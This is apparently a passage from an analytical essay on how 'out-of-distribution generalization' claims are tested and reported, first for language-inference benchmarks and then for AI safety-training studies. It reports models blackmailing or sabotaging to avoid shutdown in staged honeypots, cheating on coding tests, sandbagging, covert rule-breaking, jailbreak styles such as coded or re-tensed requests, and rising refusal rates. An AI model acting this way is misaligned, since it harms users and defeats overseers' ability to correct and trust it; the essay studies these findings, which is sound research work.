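*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this question with language models. It uses *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is playing an instrument" and contradicts "The stage is empty". The researchers removed neutral pairs, where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so every question had a yes-or-no answer and guessing would score 50%.

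They fine-tuned four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. Each run used 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. They then tested each model on the dataset it had trained on and on seven others. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

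| Test | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | statements from science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | general inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | cases where simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | examples people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
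| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | sentences scrambled into misleading near-paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The same OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. If Boglioni and colleagues had tested it on just one of these datasets, they could have reported strong OOD generalization or none, depending on which one they chose.

We can't say which of the two models generalizes better, either. Both were nearly perfect on new SNLI examples, but OPT led by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 led by 22 on WNLI.

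### Removing in-domain performance

Scores on two shifted tests may rise together during fine-tuning just because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues remove this common cause with *partial correlations*. As a model trains, they save copies of it, called checkpoints, and measure each one's accuracy on the in-domain test and on every shifted test. For each shifted test d, they fit a function f^d that predicts shifted accuracy from in-domain accuracy. The *residual* is the difference between the actual and the predicted score at checkpoint t:

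e_t^d = s_t^{ood:d} − f^d(s_t^{ind})

It resembles effective robustness, but the baseline comes from a model's own fine-tuning runs instead of from other models. The partial correlation between tests d₁ and d₂ is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ^{d₁,d₂} = corr(e^{d₁}, e^{d₂})

Four invented checkpoints illustrate the calculation. For simplicity, f is a straight line here, but the paper's main results use a flexible curve. The best-fitting lines are 25 + 0.5s for test A and 28 + 0.4s for test B, where s is in-domain accuracy.

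| Checkpoint | In-domain | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 55 | 56 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 61 | 64 | −3 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of +0.66, so success on one test appears to predict success on the other. To get the partial correlation, we multiply the two residuals at each checkpoint and add up the products:

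(2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) + (−2 × 5) + (2 × −3) = −16

We then divide by the square roots of the two sums of squares. The squared residuals sum to 16 for A and 36 for B, so the divisor is 4 × 6 = 24 and the partial correlation is −0.67. When this model does better on A than its in-domain accuracy predicts, it tends to do worse than predicted on B. (With real data, four checkpoints would be far too few to establish this.)

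Boglioni and colleagues found no overall trend in the real partial correlations. Some pairs of tests had strong positive correlations for one model and negative ones for another, and the sign could also vary between pairs for a single model. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and fine-tuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference. The researchers conclude that the correlation seems to depend on the model and the training data as well as the two tests.

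This is good evidence against assuming that a result on one shifted test carries over to another, but weaker evidence that each test measures a separate ability. If a model stays near 50% on a test throughout training, as some did on PAWS, its residuals are mostly noise and would show little correlation with those on other tests. OPT's shifted scores also swung widely during training, so some of the irregularity may come from unstable fine-tuning.

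The study covers one type of task, because few others have enough shifted test sets. Each fine-tuning set had at most 128 examples, and the models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. It was also unclear whether the test sets had been in the pretraining data. Most checks were inconclusive, though the results suggest that the models hadn't simply memorized the tests.

### Tests that share the training data's shortcuts

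Shifted tests can also disagree because some contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models trained on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a given passage. One shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated how much the models' accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

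They then ranked the models by their average reliance on five known shortcuts and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on other question-answering datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ was 0.70 for ordinary SQuAD accuracy, 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. The last two "OOD" tests were much worse than an ordinary in-distribution test for finding models that avoid these shortcuts.

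To find out why, Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the datasets that usually serve as shifted tests. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A shortcut learned from SQuAD may therefore still work on another dataset, and the model's score will look like generalization. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also one of the best tests for ranking the models. The study covers only shortcuts that researchers already knew about, and a test that fails to expose them might still reveal other weaknesses.

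### Naming the shift in a report

If results depend this much on the shift, researchers have to say which shift they tested. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data and provide a template for presenting the scope of the shift a study considers. In their terms, MNLI is a related distribution for a model trained on SNLI, and PAWS is at least partly synthetic.

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classify generalization studies along five axes: the motivation, the type of generalization, the type of data shift, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning which stages of training or testing the shift falls between. The table applies these axes to two of the tests run on OPT 30B after it was fine-tuned on SNLI.

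| Axis | Test on MNLI | Test on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical: will the model work on other text? | practical: will it work when wording misleads? |
| Type of generalization | across domains | robustness |
| Type of shift | new subjects and styles, same question | shared words no longer suggest a "yes" |
| Source of the shift | a separately collected dataset | deliberate scrambling of sentences |
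| Locus | between fine-tuning and test | between fine-tuning and test |

Suppose a paper says, "After fine-tuning, OPT 30B generalizes to out-of-distribution data." With the help of the two proposals, it could say instead:

"We fine-tuned OPT 30B on 128 yes-or-no inference questions based on image captions. It scored 96.1% on new questions from the same dataset and 86.0% on MNLI, a related dataset that covers ten genres. On PAWS, which uses scrambled sentences to mislead models, it scored 49.7%, when guessing would give 50%. All scores are averages over three runs. We do not know whether MNLI or PAWS was in the pretraining data."

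### Objections to fuller reporting

Fully describing a test takes only a few sentences, and the people who ran it already know most of the facts. Running more tests takes more resources. Boglioni and colleagues, who recommend several shifted tests, used 5,500 GPU hours for all their experiments, including training. But Štefánik and colleagues found that averaging over many shifted datasets isn't necessarily better than using one well-chosen dataset. A team that can run only one test can still explain why it chose that one and limit its claim accordingly.

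More tests wouldn't justify an unqualified claim of generalization. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that one model can hardly handle every kind of shift at once. They recommend identifying the kinds of shift and input on which a model does well or badly.

Secret training data are a more serious obstacle to describing a shift, and publishing the data doesn't fully remove it. OLMo2's training data are public, but Boglioni and colleagues found searching such a large collection harder than they had expected. Part of the description will often have to be marked "unknown", which is still useful because readers might otherwise take "out-of-distribution" to mean that the model had never trained on anything similar.

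Precise wording doesn't improve weak evidence. The rewritten claim about OPT 30B still rests on three runs with 128 examples each, and a detailed description might make that result look more rigorous than it is. But the detail lets readers judge the result for themselves. Someone who wants a model to check legal contracts would learn that this one failed on misleading wording and that nobody had tested it on contracts.

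## What safety training papers mean by out-of-distribution generalization

Papers on *safety training*, the part of training meant to stop a language model from lying, cheating or helping with crimes, often report "out-of-distribution generalization". To judge such a claim, a reader needs the same details as for OPT 30B. The reference distribution, meaning the data the test is compared with, is especially easy to miss. Safety training usually adds a small amount of data to a model that has already been trained, so a test can differ a lot from the added data but very little from the earlier training data.

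Four studies from OpenAI and Anthropic show how much "out-of-distribution generalization" can cover. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train models to reason about written safety rules. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues trained a model on documents about AIs that behave well or badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) described how Anthropic reduced blackmail and sabotage by its Claude models in staged scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reported what happened when OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness.

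| Study | Reference distribution | Test | Difference | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | not stated in the announcement | not named in the announcement | not stated | apparently, compliance with OpenAI's safety policies |
| *Teaching Claude Why* | the training set that the researchers added, such as advice to users | staged scenarios in which Claude can blackmail, sabotage or frame someone | in training a user faces the dilemma, in the test the AI does and can act on it | how often the model misbehaves |
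| Beneficial-trait training | the 5% of reinforcement learning data that rewarded the traits | 53 evaluations that other teams or researchers built independently | subject, format, grader and type of failure, in varying combinations | many, including deception, cheating on code and the quality of health advice |
| Midtraining | documents about AIs facing a choice | multiple-choice questions, chats and agent tasks | grows from one group of tests to the next | how often the model picks the better answer or action |

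### An OOD claim without a named test

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety rules into each training prompt and collects answers whose reasoning refers to them. Before fine-tuning on these answers, it deletes the rules from the prompts so that the model has to learn the rules. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the rules.

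The announcement claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gives no details. It charts results on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreaks, and on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, but doesn't identify either as the OOD test. The abstract of the full paper, *Deliberative Alignment*, lists better OOD generalization among the method's benefits, also without naming a test. Others repeat the claim without naming the scenarios, including Jagadeesh and colleagues, who write in their review of earlier work that the method improved generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios.

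The method suggests a reference distribution. Since the first stage contains no safety data, the later stages should contain all the examples from which the model learned OpenAI's rules. But those stages also teach the rules themselves, which makes it unclear what counts as new. The announcement's main example is a request for help evading the police, written in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decodes it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Even if training contained no coded requests, it contained the rule that covers this one. A test on a danger that the rules don't mention would show whether the model's caution extends beyond them. Both tests could count as an "out-of-distribution safety scenario", so the claim can't be stated precisely without the experiment's details from the full paper.

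The tests were also easier than future attacks are likely to be. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they used jailbreaks designed against models without this training, and he expects new ones aimed at the model's reasoning. He adds that OpenAI's researchers were fully aware of this.

A later paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes the remaining unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model. If that is right, a comparison with the safety data alone leaves out the earlier stage of training that best explains the failures.

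### Jailbreak tests labelled "OOD"

Academic papers on jailbreaks usually name their tests, and some label each one as in-distribution or OOD, depending on which differences the researchers consider important. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied *refusal training*, which fine-tunes a model to answer harmful requests with a short apology. They started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their smaller training set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and their larger set had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary.

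They count plain harmful requests as in-distribution and four kinds of disguised request, including persuasive arguments and changes of tense, as OOD. But the plain requests in the test came from two public datasets, while those in training came from a third. Fomin treated a change of dataset as the hard case in a leave-one-dataset-out test of detectors, whereas here the same kind of change counts as in-distribution. Neither choice is wrong, but the "OOD" scores in the two papers measure different things.

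Even after the smaller round of training, the model reliably refused plain requests but did poorly on the disguised ones. To find out why, the researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and judged the model by the best one. The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 60%, and to below 10% for two of the four. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned enough about safety in pretraining, but that refusal training fails to bring that knowledge out consistently. In their view, the attacks are OOD relative to the fine-tuning set, but the model's pretraining knowledge is enough to handle them.

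Judging a model by the best of 128 answers is very generous. Suppose it refuses an attack only 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 128 independent answers is a refusal is then

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

so the attack would appear to succeed only 8% of the time against a model that nearly always complies. The experiment shows that the model can produce refusals to these attacks. It is weaker evidence that the model understands the danger, since a few refusals could also turn up by chance.

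Wang and colleagues also explain the failure in terms of distance, using a standard result from the theory of domain adaptation. Informally,

test error ≤ training error + d(training, test) + λ

Here d is the distance between training and test prompts in the model's internal representation, and λ is an error that no amount of training removes. In plots of these representations, plain harmful requests lay well apart from ordinary requests, but disguised harmful requests were mixed in with the ordinary ones. Two other safety training methods kept every kind of attack separate from ordinary requests. The same attack can therefore be far from the training data for one model and fairly close for another, so a single label for the benchmark can't describe both cases. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a picture, however, and don't give a value for d.

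Their remedy is to train the model to reason about each request before answering. The published version, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, reports significantly better results against the OOD attacks. The paper names the attacks and the fine-tuning data, so the claim still holds up well when stated exactly: a model trained on plain harmful requests became better at refusing four kinds of disguised request.

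Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, use the word "unseen" instead. They had a language model answer personality questionnaires and a survey of social values as a kind and honest character. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and a small number of jailbreak prompts and refusals. This generally made models more robust to "unseen jailbreak domains" than ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did. Personality questionnaires look nothing like jailbreaks, so an improvement from them would be a striking case of generalization.

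Four of the tested models were base models, and the other two had already been tuned by their developers to follow instructions. Those developers may have trained them on jailbreaks in the domains missing from the added data. For these two models, "unseen" can only mean unseen during the latest fine-tuning. The base models are a better test of what the method adds, though their pretraining text could also include discussions of jailbreaks.

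### Training on advice to improve actions

*Teaching Claude Why* uses "OOD" to describe the training data. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call such a test a *honeypot evaluation* because it gives the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues used three of these evaluations, which gave Claude the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

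The researchers first trained on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on those transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the answers by generating them with an added instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act transparently. They removed the instruction before training. The actions in the transcripts stayed the same, but the assistant now gave more ethical reasons for them.

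Finally, they wrote conversations in which a user has the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
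| similar scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar scenarios, with better reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| similar scenarios, with better reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice matched the largest set of similar scenarios with 1/28 as much data. Kutasov and colleagues call it much more out-of-distribution than the other sets, meaning it is less like the evaluation. They prefer such data because a model that improves on a test unlike its training is more likely to improve in untested situations.

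That inference needs a second test, because success under one shift can be a poor predictor of success under another. For this the researchers used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of the experimental models. This second test is the strongest part of the study, because the 85-million-token set and the advice would have looked equally good on the honeypots alone.

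Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

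The advice and the honeypots have more in common than "OOD" suggests. In both, the central moral question is whether to break the rules to reach a goal. But a user faces that choice in the advice, while in the honeypots the AI faces it and can act by using tools. These differences matter to a safety team because a person can know what to advise a friend and still do the opposite.

The experiment also doesn't show that greater distance from the evaluation made the data more effective. As the last step in producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, not much better than with no added data. The unrevised conversations were just as different from the evaluation, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the quality of the answers. The description of the scenarios that resembled the evaluation mentions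 better instructions but no such rewriting. Rewriting the answers in those scenarios the same way would show whether the advice worked better because of its subject or because of its answers.

The researchers also used the honeypots to compare many versions of the data, so the best scores may be slightly better than they should be. But a fall from 22% to about 1% is too large for that to explain.

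What counts as out-of-distribution also changes if the reference distribution includes the rest of Claude's training. Most of the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, so the advice resembled earlier safety training in its format. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, because of its pretraining, Claude treats a honeypot as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in science fiction might. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the honeypots were far from Claude's safety training but close to its pretraining, and that closeness helps explain the failures.

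Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the honeypots, so the honeypots can't have been in their pretraining data. But Haiku 4.5 later trained on similar scenarios, and some experiments in the post may have started from the finished model. The figures in the table come from Sonnet 4, which had no such training.

An exact version of the claim would be:

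Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chats. We fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% in three staged scenarios where the model itself could use tools to misbehave. It also improved on a broader automated assessment.

This is still an impressive result. The model went from giving advice to acting on it without being trained to make that step.

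In a smaller, more controlled experiment, the researchers took chats in which users make harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed, leaving the requests unchanged. Mixing in these chats made scores on the honeypots improve faster during reinforcement learning. Because the requests were identical, the improvement must come from the added context. The post's introduction calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, while its results section calls the effect "small but significant".

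### Beneficial traits and the other 95% of the data

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether rewarding good behaviour in ordinary conversations would also reduce lying and cheating elsewhere. They had a language model write conversations that each combine one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances. The grader judges answers against a list of criteria.

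These conversations made up 5% of the data in a round of reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was "standard RL data". The researchers compared the result with a baseline model that had the same starting point and amount of computing power but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61 out of a maximum of 1.

The model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations with other formats and graders, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

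They then narrowed the added data, training one model on trait conversations about health alone, and tested it on 19 evaluations that were mostly or entirely about other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17. The table gives four of its scores, where higher numbers mean better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model |
|---|---|---|
| not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
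| avoiding deception in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| questions about the model's own goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Another model, trained on the traits in every domain except health and science, still improved on health and mental health evaluations, some of which use grading criteria written by physicians.

In these variants, the added conversations covered different subjects from the tests, but the model may still have practised the tested subjects elsewhere in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) write in a summary of *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* on OpenAI's blog that the second variant improved "even without these domains in training". But they excluded health and science only from the trait data. They also write in the summary that OpenAI puts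 health data into its models "across training stages", and in the paper they describe the health-only conversations as similar to typical health data for reinforcement learning. The other 95% therefore probably included health conversations, and very likely coding tasks.

The main comparison is still valid, because the baseline had the same standard data and slightly more of it. The difference between the two models must therefore come from replacing 5% of that data. We can conclude that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations reduced cheating on code, but not that it would do so in a model that had never practised coding.

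Safety training might generalize better to tasks a model has already been trained on than to new ones. Suppose the invented company from earlier had already trained its assistant to write code, and the assistant had learned both honest solutions and tricks for passing tests. Rewarding honesty in medical chats might make it use the honest solutions more often. If the assistant started a new kind of job, such as running a hospital's computer network, it might not have learned an honest way to do it. The first case is still more common for general-purpose models, since developers post-train them on most of the things people use them for.

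To find out what in the 5% was responsible, the researchers trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait rewards improved on seven. Because the conversations were the same, the gain came from what the grader rewarded. Together with the unrevised advice in Kutasov and colleagues' study, this suggests that two datasets can be equally far from a test and affect performance on it very differently.

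A more cautious model can also look more honest just because it refuses more often, even if its judgement hasn't changed. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The researchers therefore also compared the models on only the cases where neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals therefore explain at most some of the gains, although nearly twice as many refusals in everyday chats is a real drawback for users.

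Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The researchers looked at these separately to see whether the model behaved better only when a prompt looked like a test. It beat the baseline on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of the gain may depend on test-like prompts, but the gap could also arise because the two groups measure different behaviour and leave different amounts of room for improvement. The 3.6-point average is the better guide to the effect on users.

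The researchers also put hostile instructions before health questions, which changes the context but not the questions. When the models were told to act as a bad source of medical advice, the baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 on average, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice in a separate experiment, the trait-trained model again held up better. However, the comparison model in that experiment had no reinforcement learning, so the researchers acknowledge that any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

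The paper openly discusses how far its 53 evaluations are "genuinely" out of distribution. A test of deception and a test of cheating on code look different, but both may depend on a general tendency towards honesty, which the training rewarded directly. The paper treats this as part of its hypothesis, which is reasonable, because if a few broad traits control much of a model's behaviour, developers can improve that behaviour by training the traits. But "OOD" would then mean only that the situations are new to the trait training, not that the trait is.

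The same results also have a less reassuring explanation. In a discussion under *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd suggests that a network may have separate representations of honesty when someone can tell and honesty when it matters, and that training could strengthen mainly one of them. In all 53 evaluations, a grader can tell whether the model is being honest, so the results can show that honesty carries over from health to code but are much less useful for distinguishing these two kinds of honesty.

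### Tests at increasing distance from the training data

Korbak and colleagues designed their study of midtraining to address the question of distance. They wanted to know whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs makes it behave better. Tice and colleagues had earlier found that it did, and that documents about misbehaving AIs had the opposite effect.

The OpenAI researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose the better action in a difficult situation. They trained the second on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the worse action, and gave the third no such documents. They then gave all three the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the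 documents.

| Distance from the documents | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| closest | multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used to generate the documents | good documents did best, bad documents worst |
| slightly further | multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | smaller differences |
| further | seven chat evaluations | good and bad documents had similar effects on five of the seven |
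| furthest | agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | no significant difference on average |

Across all four rows, the effect of alignment midtraining fades as the tests become less like the documents, which is a negative finding for the method. If the researchers had stopped after the first two rows, they could have reported that alignment midtraining generalizes to new questions. They could even have defended calling the textbook questions "OOD", since those come from a different source. The wording of the post needs almost no correction because it states which documents the researchers used, how the tests differ from them and what happened at each degree of difference.

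On the chat evaluations, the models trained on either good or bad documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, both did substantially better, and the bad documents produced the larger improvement. A study that compared only good documents with none might have credited the improvement to the good examples. The researchers don't claim to have a good explanation, but they suggest that both sets make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning.

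The fading effect is limited evidence, partly because the researchers trained only one model for each condition, so some of the differences may be due to luck in a single run. The tests also differ in more than distance. In the closest tests a model chooses between two answers, while in the furthest it carries out a task, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to the documents. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents of another kind, or used earlier in training, might work better.

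Ordering the tests by distance is also a judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure distance. Few people would dispute that the question a document was developed from is closer to that document than a coding task is, but deciding which of two kinds of chat evaluation is closer would be much harder.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also grade their tests, from new trait conversations to independent evaluations and then to evaluations in domains that the trait data left out, but their gains did not fade in the same way. The health-only model gained an average of 11.3 points, but on only 19 evaluations, so this can't be compared directly with the 9.1 points across all 53. Graded tests like these also let readers check generalization only as far as their use requires. Someone who wants a chatbot for health questions may care only about the early tests, while someone who wants an agent to work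 unsupervised needs the results from the left-out domains.

Anthropic's results with documents were much better than OpenAI's. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which they call "extremely OOD" relative to their evaluations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues also found that good documents worked better than bad ones in a blackmail scenario, so had that been their only distant test, the two companies would have seemed to agree. Anthropic also found improvements on a broader assessment. However, its documents described the character of the model it was training, while OpenAI's told stories about AIs in general. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, while OpenAI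 used only mathematics, coding and reasoning. Neither team tried the other's documents or post-training, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

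## What safety tests can show about deployment

Suppose a developer avoids all the faults described so far by using a safety test that is new to the model at every stage of training and reporting which data the test differs from and how. A good result could still mislead readers about deployment. The model may have learned a different rule from the one its developers meant to teach, or the test may measure something easier than the danger they worry about. The model may also recognize that it is being tested.

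### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so agents can always be tested on new ones. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end.

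The researchers then tested the agent on new levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

"Reach the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" require the same actions on every training level, so an agent following either rule earns the same reward. New levels with the coin in its usual place can't reveal which rule the agent learned. Levels with the coin moved can't reveal it either if the tester looks only at how well the agent moves.

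| Test on new levels | Agent that learned to reach the coin | Agent that learned to run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| coin at the end, tester counts coins | succeeds | succeeds |
| coin elsewhere, tester counts obstacles passed | succeeds | succeeds |
| coin elsewhere, tester counts coins | succeeds | often fails |

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The two failures can produce the same score, since an agent that falls into the first pit also misses the coin. The difference matters to a safety team because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

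In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting them after they had more than they could use, because they had learned to value keys as if collecting them earned rewards.

Putting the coin in a random place in even a few per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun error much rarer. Herd recommends this kind of broad training, which is easy to do once someone has noticed that the coin never moves. But developers of a general-purpose assistant have to guess which of the countless regularities in their data could matter.

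Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to language models in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with worked examples in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When a new expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples were all correct, but they were consistent with both "always ask something before you answer" and "ask for what you need".

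Safety can also fail to carry over to new kinds of input even when skill does. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that models adapted to inputs in a changed written form often stayed nearly as useful but gave harmful answers much more often.

The invented company's assistant could have the same problem as the CoinRun agent. It may have learned to be honest about what it knows and does, or only to avoid unsupported medical claims and add a cautious phrase. Either way, it would do well on new medical chats and probably on legal ones. But if it learned only the narrower behavior, it could still claim to have run a check it had skipped on a tool-using task.

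### Covert actions as a stand-in for scheming

In AI safety, *scheming* means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers can't yet measure it directly, because current models lack the coherent long-term goals it requires. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, therefore jointly studied a proxy called *covert actions*. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

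The study used deliberative alignment to train two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explains that each training scenario gave the model a task it could complete only by breaking a stated rule. The right response was to refuse and report the conflict. A model could get a perfect score on these scenarios by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical ones that it could solve honestly.

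They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios in total, for other kinds of misbehaviour. Some gave the model a chance to sabotage work, and others tested for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The settings included software engineering, company offices and strategic games. According to OpenAI, different researchers built these evaluations independently, with different methods.

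| Measurement | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| covert actions by o3, 26 evaluations | 13.0% | 0.4% | 97% |
| covert actions by o4-mini, 26 evaluations | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| deception in conversations like real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that training against secret rule-breaking also reduces other covert actions. Hobbhahn found the result slightly better than expected. Readers can check in what sense the tests were "out-of-distribution", because the researchers say what they trained on and how the tests differed. But only the scenarios were new to the models. During training, the models learned written principles that forbid any covert action or strategic deception, which covers everything the evaluations looked for.

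About six researchers spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged action, and they kept only the cases in which the model clearly stated a deceptive intention. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the figures, but doubling both would leave the relative reduction unchanged. A bigger worry is that training examples were selected partly for good reasoning, which may have made the trained models less likely to write down a bad intention. The strict count would then miss some of their covert actions.

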